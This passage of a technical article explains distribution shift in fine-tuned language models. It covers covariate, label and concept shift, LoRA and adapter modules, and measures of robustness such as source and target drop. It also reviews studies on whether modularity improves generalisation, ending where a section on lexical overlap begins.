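# Robustness of language models to distribution shift, and whether modularity can improve it

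## Distribution shift, fine-tuning and modules

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Developers first train it on a large, general collection of writing, then often train it further on a smaller dataset for one purpose, such as sorting customer complaints or answering questions about contracts. The model tends to do well on new examples from the same dataset and worse on examples from elsewhere, even when a person would consider the task the same. *Robustness to distribution shift* is how well the model maintains its performance on those other examples. One proposal for improving it is *modularity*, which means building the model from parts that developers train separately, so that what the model learns for one task or domain stays in its own part.

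### Kinds of shift

Each example pairs an input x with its correct output y, such as a review with its sentiment or an English sentence with its French translation. Distribution shift occurs when a model's training examples follow one probability distribution, P(x, y), and the examples it is used on follow a different one, Q(x, y). This matters because training chooses parameters to minimize average error on a finite sample from P, and the usual guarantees about new examples hold only if those examples also come from P. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, gives the example of a translation system trained mostly on news articles that then has to translate social media comments.

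The bare inequality covers too much to be useful. Reverse every label in a two-way classification task, as Michel suggests, and only the distribution has changed, yet a model that had learned the first task perfectly would now fail completely. Researchers therefore ask which factor of the distribution has moved. There are two ways to factor it:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes, so that Q(x) ≠ P(x), but the relation between input and label, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, if a sentiment classifier is trained on reviews of existing products, reviews of a later product may contain new vocabulary, though praise still indicates positive sentiment. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) treats changes in what people type into a deployed model as covariate shift. Such a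 shift should not harm a model that has learned P(y | x) for every possible x. But training establishes that relation only where there are enough examples, and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) describes the problems that arise when inputs from a sparsely covered region become common in use. A standard correction weights each training example by Q(x)/P(x), because the weighted expected error under P equals the expected error under Q. This works only where P(x) is above zero, so it cannot correct for kinds of sentence that are missing from the training set.

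*Label shift* is a change in how often each label occurs, so Q(y) ≠ P(y), while P(x | y) stays fixed. Take a classifier that tracks opinion of a politician in tweets, an example from González and colleagues. Suppose that half the tweets in its training data were hostile, and that a certain phrase is twice as common in hostile tweets as in friendly ones. A tweet with that phrase is then hostile with probability 2/3. If a scandal raises the share of hostile tweets to four in five, the probability becomes 8/9, even though the phrase is still twice as common in hostile tweets. The change in P(y) has therefore changed P(y | x) too. Multiplying the model's probability for each label by Q(y)/P(y) and rescaling corrects for this. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) estimates the new label frequencies from a classifier's predictions on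 unlabelled data. This correction doesn't require modules, so label shift lends little support to the case for them.

*Concept shift*, in which P(y | x) itself changes for reasons other than label frequency, is harder to deal with. (*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) uses "label shift" for what Michel and González and colleagues call concept shift.) It can happen over time, as when a negative word becomes slang for something good, an example from *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025). It can also happen between domains. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and a compliment in a review of mascara. A model that sees only the sentence cannot get both reviews right. One remedy is to add a marker of the domain, "software" or "cosmetics", to the input, which removes the contradiction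 and leaves at most covariate shift. A separate module for each domain could do the same, provided that something picks the right one.

Real changes seldom fall neatly under one heading. Most studies of shift in language compare *domains*, a word without a precise definition; it refers broadly to collections of text that differ in topic or style, such as telephone calls, government documents and biomedical papers. Researchers commonly class a change of domain as covariate shift, although it can change some of the correct labels too. Michel also describes *sub-population shift*, in which the training data are a mixture of domains and only the proportions change:

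P = α₁P₁ + … + αₖPₖ  becomes  Q = β₁P₁ + … + βₖPₖ

This setting suits a modular model best, since the model could have a module for each Pᵢ and a rule that handles the proportions. This reasoning does not cover a domain missing from the training mixture.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the frozen base

*Pretraining* is the first, general stage of training. The model usually learns to predict the next word or a hidden word, so this stage needs no labels. It produces a *base model* with weights θ. *Fine-tuning* continues training on a dataset D for a particular task or domain. Full fine-tuning starts from θ and repeatedly adjusts all the weights to lower the loss L on D, which produces a second model as large as the first.

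For large models this is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, worked out the cost for GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters: a hundred fully fine-tuned copies would take about 35 terabytes of storage, against about 354 gigabytes for one shared base and a hundred small modules. The alternative is to freeze θ and train only a small set of parameters φ. In the notation of *Adapters* (2023), slightly adapted, training then looks for

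φ* = argmin L(D; θ, φ), with φ free and θ fixed.

The loss and the dataset are the same as in full fine-tuning, and only the set of trainable parameters differs.

Fine-tuned language models involve three distributions: the pretraining data, the fine-tuning data and the data the model is used on. "Out-of-distribution" normally means different from the fine-tuning data. A court opinion is out-of-distribution for a model fine-tuned on film reviews, even though the pretraining data may well have included thousands of court opinions. (Outsiders often cannot check, because many developers do not publish their pretraining data.) Some out-of-distribution input therefore differs only from the fine-tuning data, which is one reason to think a frozen base model might help.

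### What a module is

*Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest survey of modularity. It defines a module as a self-contained unit of computation that training can update without changing the other parameters. It describes four ways in which modular systems differ: what each module computes, how the system routes inputs to modules, how it combines their outputs, and how developers train them.

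The most familiar answer to the question of what a module computes is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, the method of Hu and colleagues. A neural network consists largely of weight matrices that multiply the vectors passing through it. LoRA leaves such a matrix W frozen and adds to it the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the *rank* r is a small number that the developer chooses. The module has r(d + k) parameters, while W has dk. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 8, the module has 65,536 parameters, 1/256 of the matrix's roughly 16.8 million. The low rank limits what the module can do. For any input x, the vector BAx is a combination of the eight columns of B, so the module can change the matrix's output in at most eight independent directions. B is zero at the start of training, so the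 module initially leaves the base model's behaviour unchanged. In practice, a constant factor, α/r, scales the product BA. Developers can switch tasks by subtracting this scaled product from the merged matrix and adding another module's.

*Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu et al., 2019) applied the older *bottleneck adapter* to text models. This adapter is a small network added inside each layer. It compresses the layer's d-dimensional vector h to m dimensions, applies a nonlinear function f, expands the result back to d dimensions and adds it to h: h ← h + f(hW_down)W_up. Each adapter has 2md + d + m parameters and starts out close to the identity function, so at first it barely changes the base model's behavior.

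*Routing* is the choice of modules for an input. A router gives each module j a score αⱼ, which is either 0 or 1 (off or on) in hard routing and a weight in soft routing, where the weights add up to one. The router may be a rule fixed in advance, such as sending every legal document to the legal module, or a small network with its own parameters, which learns from data which module suits which input.

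When more than one module is active, the system has to combine them. It can take a weighted average of their outputs, Σ αⱼhⱼ, where hⱼ is module j's output. It can also add or average the modules' weights before any input arrives (*merging*), or run the modules in sequence so that one works on the output of another. These operations are not equivalent. Because a network's layers are nonlinear, averaging the outputs of two networks generally gives a different result from running one network with their averaged weights.

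Developers may train all the modules together with the shared weights, add new modules one at a time as tasks arrive, or attach them to a finished base model. In many *mixture-of-experts* models, the experts and the router learn at the same time from the same stream of data. Such a model has a modular structure, but its experts have not learned separately, so an argument that relies on separate training does not automatically apply to it.

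### Two senses of isolation

When people say that modules "do not interfere" with one another, they may mean one of two things. The first is *parameter isolation*, which means that training one module leaves the weights of the others unchanged. This is guaranteed if the base model and the earlier modules stay frozen. Houlsby and colleagues rely on it when they claim that a system of adapters has perfect memory of its earlier tasks, because switching the new adapter off and the old one back on makes the system compute exactly what it computed before.

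*Behavioural isolation* is a stronger property: adding, changing or removing a module alters what the system does only on that module's own task or domain. Frozen weights do not secure it. Suppose that two LoRA modules are active on the same matrix. The output is then

h = Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x

Adding the second module changes h for every input on which B₂A₂x is not zero, even though B₁ and A₁ stay the same. Nothing in the second module's training makes that product zero on text from other domains. A change to one hidden vector also indirectly affects all those computed after it, as He, Ma and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*. In later layers, the first module therefore receives vectors unlike those it was trained on, which is in effect a distribution shift caused by the second module.

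A hard router that switches each module on only for its own domain would restore behavioural isolation. The isolation would then depend entirely on the router, which would have no obvious module to choose for an input from a new domain.

### The argument for modularity

The survey by Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues connects modules to robustness by way of a condition. *If* each module corresponds to an independent and reusable mechanism in the world, then a local change in the world calls for an update to one module, and the rest of the model can stay as it is. This is a claim about cheap repair once examples of the new data are to hand. The hope that a modular model will cope with new data before anyone retrains it is more ambitious, and it rests on five premises:

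1. Fine-tuned models fail under shift partly because they learn *data features*, properties of the input that predict the right answer in the training data but not in every setting where the task arises.
2. A separately trained module keeps what it learns apart from the rest of the system.
3. What the module learns is the task and not the dataset.
4. A router can choose the right module for an unfamiliar input.
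5. Developers can combine modules for tasks on which they trained none of them.

For new data on a known task, the argument needs premises 1 to 4. For instance, if models failed only because they had too little fine-tuning data, they would have learned nothing misleading that needed to be contained, and separating the parts would not address the problem. Good modules are also of little use if the system sends a medical question to the module for contracts.

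Premise 3 concerns what the system has learned, whereas premise 2 concerns only where the system stores it. Premise 3 is the easiest to overlook because premise 2 can seem to include it. Training a module minimises the same loss on the same dataset as full fine-tuning would. If a word happens to accompany one label throughout that dataset, relying on the word lowers the loss in either case. A module's small size limits how much it can learn, but a shortcut of this sort may need very little capacity. Perfect isolation would then keep the shortcut out of other tasks, but the shortcut would remain whenever the module is used on a new dataset for its own task.

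New tasks also require premise 5. Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues give the example of parsing sentences in Guaraní, a South American language that had no annotated parsing data. One can train a language module on plain Guaraní text and a parsing module on another language, then run them together. Whether they can parse Guaraní depends on how they interact, and neither was trained with the other.

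## How much fine-tuned models lose under shift, and how the loss is measured

The argument for modularity starts from the claim that fine-tuned models fail under distribution shift. Some do fail badly, but others lose almost nothing, and part of this difference comes from which scores researchers subtract to calculate the loss. A single invented example can illustrate the measures.

### Accuracy and the two drops

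A developer fine-tunes a base model on hotel reviews to separate favourable from unfavourable ones. The model labels 92% of new hotel reviews correctly but only 80% of restaurant reviews, so its *OOD accuracy* is 80%. This figure matters most to anyone who has to use the model on restaurant reviews, but it doesn't show whether the shift lowered the model's accuracy, because 80% may be the best that any model of this size could do on those reviews.

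The obvious next step is to subtract. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, call the difference between the two scores the *source drop*. With SS for the score of a model trained and tested on the source domain, and ST for its score on the target domain,

SD = SS − ST = 92 − 80 = 12

The two scores come from different test sets, however, and restaurant reviews may just be harder to judge (more sarcastic, say, or more often mixed). To find out, the developer fine-tunes a second copy of the base model on restaurant reviews and tests it on new restaurant reviews. Suppose it scores 83%. With TT for this score, the *target drop* is

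TD = TT − ST = 83 − 80 = 3

The remaining nine points are the gap between the two in-domain scores. In general, SD = TD + (SS − TT), so a model can seem to lack robustness when the target domain is just harder. Here, three quarters of the drop would have occurred even if the developer had trained on reviews from the target domain.

The target drop also gives a rough estimate of how much a modular system could gain. With a restaurant module and a router that picked it, the gain would be about three points, which a developer might reasonably decide is not worth the trouble. However, TT requires labelled data from the target domain, and people usually worry about shift because they lack such data.

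Either drop can be negative. Suppose the restaurant model scores 88% on hotel reviews. Its source drop is 83 − 88 = −5, so its developer sees an improvement. But the hotel model scores 92% on the same reviews, so the target drop is 92 − 88 = 4. Calderon and colleagues call this case "unobserved". In their "observed" case, the source drop is positive and the target drop is negative. For example, if the hotel model scored 85% on restaurant reviews, its source drop would be 92 − 85 = 7, but it would beat the restaurant model, so the target drop would be 83 − 85 = −2. They call the case "classic" when both drops are positive. When both are negative, there is no robustness problem.

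Averaged over the two directions of the original example, the source drop is (12 − 5)/2 = 3.5 and the target drop is (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5. The averages match because differences in difficulty cancel when every domain serves equally often as source and as target. They do not cancel in a study that trains on one ordinary dataset and tests only on sets built to be difficult.

### Effective robustness and correlated residuals

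Models that are more accurate in-distribution tend to be more accurate out of distribution (OOD) too, and neither drop accounts for this. Suppose the developer has tested many comparable models on both kinds of review and found that restaurant accuracy follows the line f(x) = 1.5x − 60, where x is hotel accuracy. The line predicts 78% on restaurants for a model that scores 92% on hotels. The developer's model scored 80%, so its *effective robustness*, its OOD accuracy minus the predicted value, is +2 percentage points.

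Another model scores 88% on hotels and 75% on restaurants. The line predicts 72% on restaurants, so the model's effective robustness is +3. Its OOD accuracy is lower than the first model's and its source drop is larger (13 points), but it does better on restaurants than its in-distribution accuracy predicts. The first model is still the better choice for a restaurant owner. Effective robustness helps show whether a change of method improves robustness beyond making the model more accurate in general, which is what is claimed for modularity. The value depends on which models were used to fit the line, and there is no obviously correct set.

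One may then wonder whether a model that does better than expected on one unfamiliar test set also does so on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, answer this with a *partial correlation*. They save a model at several checkpoints during fine-tuning, test every checkpoint in-distribution and on several OOD sets, and fit a curve for each OOD set that predicts its accuracy from the in-distribution accuracy. The residual e is what remains after subtracting the prediction, which makes it effective robustness measured along one training run (the term is not theirs). For two OOD sets the partial correlation is

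ρ = corr(e₁, e₂)

Suppose the hotel model has four checkpoints, and the developer adds a second OOD set, made up of posts from a travel forum. The restaurant line stays the same, and the forum line is x − 20.

| Hotel accuracy | Restaurants: actual | predicted | residual | Forum: actual | predicted | residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 62 | 60 | +2 | 59 | 60 | −1 |
| 84 | 64 | 66 | −2 | 63 | 64 | −1 |
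| 88 | 70 | 72 | −2 | 73 | 68 | +5 |
| 92 | 80 | 78 | +2 | 69 | 72 | −3 |

The two columns of actual accuracy have a correlation of about 0.69, but this isn't good evidence that robustness on restaurant reviews carries over to the forum, because both accuracies rise as the model learns the task. The residuals, which remove this shared effect, have a correlation of about −0.67, so checkpoints that do better than expected on one set tend to do worse than expected on the other.

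### Losses between everyday domains

Calderon and colleagues measured how large the drops are when the target domain isn't chosen for its difficulty. They assembled seven tasks: sentiment analysis, natural language inference, aspect-based sentiment analysis, question answering, question generation, summarisation and writing titles for reviews. Each task had five or six domains, such as kinds of product, genres of text or subjects of Wikipedia articles, with enough labelled data in every domain to use it as source or target. They measured more than 14,000 shifts across 21 models, counting all combinations of models, domains and training conditions. The fine-tuned models were from the generation of RoBERTa, DeBERTa, T5 and BART and had between 60 and 737 million parameters, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

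Most of the average drops were small. The large version of RoBERTa fell from an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 95.8 in-domain to 92.8 across domains in sentiment analysis, and from 89.3 to 87.8 in natural language inference. In question answering it lost 0.3 points. In text generation, the large models lost between 0 and 1.3 points, but these scores measure semantic similarity to a reference text, so the points aren't comparable to F1 points.

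The exception was aspect-based sentiment analysis, where the model has to identify what a review comments on, such as the battery or the waiter, and judge the opinion of each. RoBERTa's score fell from 73.3 to 49.4, probably because laptop and restaurant reviews comment on almost completely different things, while the words for liking and disliking them change less.

Some pairs of domains also have much larger drops than the average. In sentiment analysis, RoBERTa lost three points on average, but the worst source drop was 13.9 points and the worst target drop was 19.8. Larger models generally lost less, most clearly in the classification tasks. More fine-tuning data raised accuracy both within and across domains, but the gap between the two accuracies narrowed only in classification and widened in generation.

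For fine-tuned models, the classic case, in which both drops are positive, made up more than half of the shifts in most tasks, so the robustness problem was real. But the source drop alone can mislead, because by definition it includes the difference in difficulty between domains. Source drops varied more widely than target drops in every task. In natural language inference, the difference in difficulty accounted for 83% of the variance in the source drop and 6% of the variance in the target drop. The first percentage is weak evidence, given how the source drop is defined. The correlations between scores are better evidence. A model's score on a new domain followed the score of a model trained on that domain (a rank correlation of 0.82) and bore little relation to its score on its own training domain (−0.28). Aspect-based sentiment analysis was again different, with both correlations close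 to zero.

The study also compared fine-tuned models with larger ones given only four worked examples in the prompt. For these *few-shot* models, a shift means that the examples come from a different domain than the test item. On a reduced set of three domains per task, the best fine-tuned model for sentiment analysis fell from 95.5 to 91.7, while GPT-4 fell from 95.2 to 94.7. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, the fine-tuned model fell from 74.4 to 47.2 and GPT-3.5 from 52.7 to 51.9, so the fine-tuned model's lead of more than twenty points disappeared under shift. GPT-3.5 had a smaller drop partly because its score was lower to begin with. In four of the seven tasks, including natural language inference and question answering, the fine-tuned model still scored higher across domains, even against models many times its size.

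The question-answering domains all came from one dataset, which the researchers divided by subject, and the natural language inference domains were all genres within another. The annotators' instructions, the format and the way of writing questions stayed the same across domains. A drop of about a point between a model's home genre and another genre is therefore evidence about changes of topic, but not evidence that the model would lose as little on a different dataset.

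### One task, eight datasets

Boglioni and colleagues tested that second kind of change using *natural language inference*, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "a man is playing a guitar on stage" entails that a man is making music but leaves open whether he is famous. The researchers removed the third category because datasets define it differently. They turned the task into a yes-or-no question that the model answers with its next word, so chance accuracy is 50%.

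The researchers used two families of models, OPT from Meta (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and the newer OLMo2 from the Allen Institute for AI (7 to 32 billion). They tuned each model with LoRA on 128 examples from either SNLI, whose premises are image captions, or MNLI, which covers ten genres of speech and writing. They then tested it on the other dataset and six more. SciTail is derived from science exams, WNLI requires working out what a pronoun refers to, and RTE is a general collection. The other three are adversarial. PAWS has pairs of sentences with scrambled words that look like paraphrases, ANLI has items that people wrote to fool earlier models, and HANS targets three superficial shortcuts. The researchers repeated every run three times and used the checkpoint with the best in-distribution score.

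These are the mean accuracies, in per cent, of the largest model of each family after tuning on SNLI:

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT answers 96% of the questions correctly on captions but only 50% on PAWS, which is no better than chance. Boglioni and colleagues did not train models on PAWS, so the target drop cannot be calculated. Some of the 46-point difference must be due to PAWS being harder, but that cannot explain all of it, because OLMo2 reaches almost 70% on PAWS after the same tuning on captions.

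Whether OPT or OLMo2 is more robust depends on the test set. OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail, OLMo2 leads by 20 on PAWS, and the two are nearly tied on MNLI and RTE. Their in-distribution scores differ by two points, far too little to explain the gaps on SciTail and PAWS.

Whether more training examples improve accuracy under shift also depends on the test set. When OPT 30B was trained on 32, 64 and 128 examples from SNLI, its in-distribution accuracy was 75.8%, 94.5% and 96.1%, and its accuracy on MNLI rose too, from 62.5% to 78.8% and then 86.0%. Its accuracy on PAWS stayed near 50% (50.9%, 53.0%, 49.7%), while on HANS it rose from 53.4% to 64.7% and then fell to 58.8%. Testing only on MNLI would therefore suggest that the model was steadily learning the task, even though its gains did not transfer to PAWS.

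The partial correlations generalise this observation. For some models and pairs of test sets they are strongly positive, so a checkpoint with good residuals on one test set tends to have good residuals on the other. For another model, the correlation between the same two test sets can be negative. The researchers found no trend with model size, family or training dataset. Plain accuracies in the same experiment would have suggested a more consistent pattern, since OPT 30B beats most of its rivals on most test sets. However, it is also the largest model of its family and usually the most accurate in-distribution.

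The changes of sign should be interpreted with caution. Where a model is at chance, as OPT models of every size are on WNLI, there is no real variation to correlate, and the residuals are mostly noise. The study also covers only one task, with three training runs and unusually small training sets, and checks for whether the models had seen the test items during pretraining were mostly inconclusive. These results therefore don't establish that robustness on different test sets is unrelated in general. The table above does show that a good result on one OOD test set may not carry over to another. A new architecture reported to be more robust because it gained ten points on HANS may have gained nothing on PAWS, or lost points there, and only testing on more sets can rule this out.

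Every tuned model in this study consisted of a frozen base and a LoRA module, so the results bear directly on modularity. Freezing the base protected its weights, but the system still failed on other datasets for the module's task. These losses between datasets are much larger than the 1.5-point drop that Calderon and colleagues found between genres of MNLI. The comparison is loose because the two studies differ in many other ways (Calderon and colleagues trained on 50,000 examples per domain), but it fits the suspicion behind the third premise, that a module may learn its dataset instead of its task.

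### What fine-tuning adds on unseen data

A drop is the difference between a model's scores on two test sets. It doesn't show whether fine-tuning made the model better or worse on unseen data. Results from 2026 include both outcomes.

Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*, fine-tuned models of one to two billion parameters on Italian medical texts for five tasks, including finding the names of diseases and drugs and answering exam questions. They kept six datasets out of training. For comparison, they gave the untuned models four worked examples and a decoder that permits only well-formed output, so that any gain from tuning would not come merely from learning the format. On the unseen datasets, tuning raised scores from 24.1 to 35.9 for a Llama model, from 33.2 to 39.3 for a Qwen model, and from 27.6 to 31.4 for a Gemma model that had also had extra pretraining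 on medical text.

Fine-tuning helped out of distribution, but it helped much more in distribution, where the same Qwen model went from 36.8 to 63.9. The two averages are hard to compare because the unseen sets cover only entity recognition and question answering. But on those two tasks alone, the gains were still about 24 to 35 points in distribution, against 4 to 12 on the unseen sets. On the datasets used for fine-tuning, the tuned Qwen model, with 1.7 billion parameters, beat a prompted Qwen model with 32 billion by 9.2 points, but it trailed the larger model by 22.4 points on the unseen ones.

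*TURTLEAI* (Wen, Staub and Singla, 2026) reports a case in which the gain from fine-tuning vanished under shift. The task, taken from programming lessons for grades 3 to 6, is to write a Python program that draws the geometric pattern shown in a picture. Fine-tuning Qwen2-VL-72B, a vision-language model, on about 738,000 synthetic pairs of picture and program raised its success rate on 102 real exercises from 11.8% to 35.3%. On hand-drawn versions of the same exercises, which had the same correct programs, the rate went from 7.8% to 6.9%.

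That decline amounts to one drawing out of 102, from eight solved before fine-tuning to seven after, so "no gain" describes it better than "loss". Two smaller models improved on the hand-drawn set, from none to seven and from three to ten. The 72-billion-parameter model's source drop grew from 4 points to 28 although its performance on hand-drawn pictures hardly changed, so a larger drop does not necessarily mean that a model has become worse under shift. A large gap can also occur without fine-tuning. OpenAI's o3, which had no training on this benchmark, solved 40.2% of the clean exercises and 8.8% of the hand-drawn ones, while OpenAI's o4-mini solved 36.3% and 28.4%.

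Whether a model appears to generalise can depend on the measure used. Podstawski (2026), in *Generalization Boundaries of Fine-Tuned Small Language Models for Graph Structural Inference*, used LoRA to teach three models of three to four billion parameters to estimate properties of networks, such as density or the number of triangles, from a written list of their connections. He trained them on two families of random networks and tested them on a third. The rank correlation between estimates and true values, which depends only on whether the model puts the networks in the right order, fell from about 0.99 to between 0.89 and 0.96. R², the share of the variation in the true values that the estimates account for, fell from about 0.97 to between 0.47 and 0.80. A model that estimated every value at half its true size would have a perfect rank correlation and a poor R². The tuned models can therefore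 still rank unfamiliar networks by density, but their numerical estimates are unreliable. The input format also mattered. When the text listed connections one by one instead of grouping them by node, R² for one model on one unseen family was 0.06.

### Controlled shifts in reasoning

Datasets from different sources differ in many ways at once, so comparing results on them seldom shows which difference caused the loss. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) built a task that let them vary one thing at a time. The model receives a short string of symbols and a list of operations, such as reversing the string or removing duplicates, and must give the result of applying the operations in order. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B either on the final answers alone or on *chains of thought*, which write out the string after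 every operation.

After training on problems with three operations, the accuracies on longer problems were:

| Operations in the test problem | With chain of thought | Answer only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.3% | 75.9% |
| 5 | 95.7% | 30.2% |
| 7 | 88.9% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 5.1% |

Part of the drop occurs because nine operations are harder than three for any model. If any single mistake makes the answer wrong, and if steps were as reliable in long problems as in short ones, a model with 99.3% accuracy on three operations should get about 0.993³, or 98%, on nine. The measured accuracy was 79%, so the individual steps also became less reliable once the problem was longer than any in training.

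The tuned model handled new combinations of operations fairly well. When one operation appeared in training only on its own, never in a chain, the model still solved between 67% and 87% of nine-step problems, depending on the operation. In this setting, average accuracy at seven steps fell from 85.4% to 67.6% when the written steps left out an explicit note of the remaining operations and the current string.

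Liang and colleagues support this with a theorem. Let R be the expected loss on the final answer after T steps, and let Rᵢ be the expected loss on step i alone when everything before it is correct. If each step has k tokens and B is the largest possible loss on a token, then

R ≤ (Bk / log 2) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

The factor in front of the sum does not grow with the number of steps, although the sum may. The bound covers new combinations of familiar steps. If the steps themselves are distributed differently in use than in training, the sum gains an extra term for each step, equal to the largest difference in expected loss between the two distributions that any model in the class could have. The theorem does not guarantee that these terms are small. It therefore gives good reason to expect that a model that has learned to reverse and to substitute can do both in a new order, but no reason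 to expect that it can handle a new alphabet.

In less artificial settings, the measured effect of fine-tuning also depends on the test, and the quality of the written reasoning matters in ways that are hard to predict. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tuned two eight-billion-parameter models on solutions to abstract puzzles in logic and number sequences, collected from larger "teacher" models. On realistic tasks in ordinary language, including detective stories and checking claims from Twitter, tuning brought gains of up to 14.6 points. On the puzzles themselves, solutions from the weaker teacher made Qwen3-8B worse in 43 of 48 combinations of training data, method and test. That teacher solved only a third of the deductive puzzles, yet its deductive solutions produced the best average on the realistic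 tasks for both models.

### Shift and forgetting

Some of those 43 declines are *forgetting*, in which fine-tuning weakens an ability the model already had. For example, a model trained on deductive puzzles may become worse at continuing number sequences. This differs from loss under shift, in which a model does worse at its own task in a new domain. Writers on robustness often treat the two together because both show up as low scores outside the fine-tuning data.

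The two involve different comparisons. Let A(θ, D) be the accuracy of a model with weights θ on test set D, with θ₀ for the base model and θ₁ for the fine-tuned one. Then

loss under shift = A(θ₁, source) − A(θ₁, target), for the same task

forgetting = A(θ₀, other task) − A(θ₁, other task)

Loss under shift is the difference between one model's accuracy on two test sets, whereas forgetting is a drop in accuracy on the same test after fine-tuning. Suppose the hotel model answered 70% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly before it was fine-tuned on hotel reviews, and 60% afterward. That ten-point drop is forgetting, and testing the model on restaurant reviews would not reveal it.

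In the intermediate case, which is easy to misread, the base model could already judge restaurant reviews to some extent when prompted. If it got 76% right, fine-tuning on hotels improved its accuracy on restaurants by four points, despite the source drop of twelve. Ferrazzi and colleagues found this pattern in the medical models. If it got 85% right, fine-tuning made it five points worse at the task it was meant to learn, and the developer would have done better to use the base model for restaurant reviews. Readers can't tell these situations apart when a study reports only the tuned model's scores.

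The distinction between forgetting and loss under shift matters for modular systems. Removing the hotel module from a frozen base undoes the forgetting, as with the adapters of Houlsby and colleagues, but no similar step undoes loss under shift. The system gets 80% on restaurant reviews with the hotel module and the base model's score without it. There is a good deal of evidence that modules prevent forgetting, but it doesn't show that they make a model more robust on its own task.

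### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

All the tuned models discussed so far learned by *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce supplied answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Two much-cited 2025 papers favour reinforcement learning, but they study different kinds of loss.

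*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tests how fine-tuned models perform under shift. In one of its tasks, a card game, the model must combine four cards into an expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as ten during training, but as eleven, twelve and thirteen in the test. Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse under the new rule than it had been before training, while reinforcement learning made it better. The conditions favoured this result, because a program can check the answers and the shift changes one explicit rule. Reinforcement learning also worked only after some supervised fine-tuning, which the model needed before it would produce answers in a usable form.

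In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared models that had become equally good at a new task, and found that those trained by reinforcement learning had lost less of their other abilities than those trained by supervised fine-tuning. They trace this to how far the tuned model's outputs on the new task have moved from the base model's, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Because reinforcement learning works on answers that the model already tends to give, it usually finds a solution close to the base model. In a small experiment where they could construct supervised data that also led to a close solution, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The advantage thus seems to come from moving a shorter distance, and only indirectly from the training method.

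Supervised fine-tuning does not always lead to memorisation. Liang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, and their model solved four in five problems three times as long as any it had trained on when the training data spelled out the steps, but only one in twenty when the data gave just the answers. So the content of the supervised examples can matter as much as the choice between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That choice is also separate from the choice of which weights to train, because either method can update a whole model or a single LoRA module. If an experiment compares a module trained by reinforcement learning with a monolithic model trained on fixed answers, the two differ in both training method and modularity, so a better score for the module would not show that modularity was the reason.

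## Features of the task and features of the data

A fine-tuned model can answer correctly by relying on patterns that also hold on other datasets or on patterns that hold only on the dataset it was trained on. In-distribution accuracy doesn't distinguish the two. The argument for modularity depends on this distinction because it assumes that a module learns the task and not the dataset.

### Defining the two kinds

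A feature is any property of the input that one can check without knowing the answer, such as whether a film review mentions a certain director. Let E be a set of settings in which people pose the same task, each with its own distribution P_e(x, y), and let one of them supply the training data. Suppose that a feature s points to the label y_s. Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, measure the strength of this link by the feature's *predictivity*:

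ρ_e(s) = P_e(y = y_s | x has feature s)

The feature predicts its label in a setting if ρ_e(s) is higher than the label's overall frequency there. Relative to E, a *task feature* predicts the same label in every setting. A *data feature* does so in the training setting but fails to in at least one other. (Lamb and colleagues ask more of their "core feature", which must determine the label completely. Few properties of ordinary text would qualify.)

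The same property can be a task feature relative to one E and a data feature relative to another, even for the same model. In SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the name "Spielberg" occurs mostly in favourable sentences. If E contains only reviews by the same critics from the same years, the name is a task feature, and a person guessing the sentiment of a half-legible review would do well to use it. If E also contains reviews of a Spielberg film that critics disliked, the name is a data feature.

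Negation in natural language inference is a harder case. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, note that "not" often appears in the contradictions of standard training sets, so on those sets it is a task feature. It stops being one once E includes pairs like "the shop is not open" and "the shop is closed", where the first sentence entails the second. A more careful version of the feature is that the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis repeats some of its words without one. This version correctly labels "I don't care" and "I care" a contradiction, and it looks like real reasoning. But "the man who did not sing danced" entails "the man danced", so this version also becomes a data feature when E includes such sentences. Tests on more datasets can show that something is a data feature, but not that it is a task feature in every setting where someone might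 pose the task.

### The lexical-overlap rule

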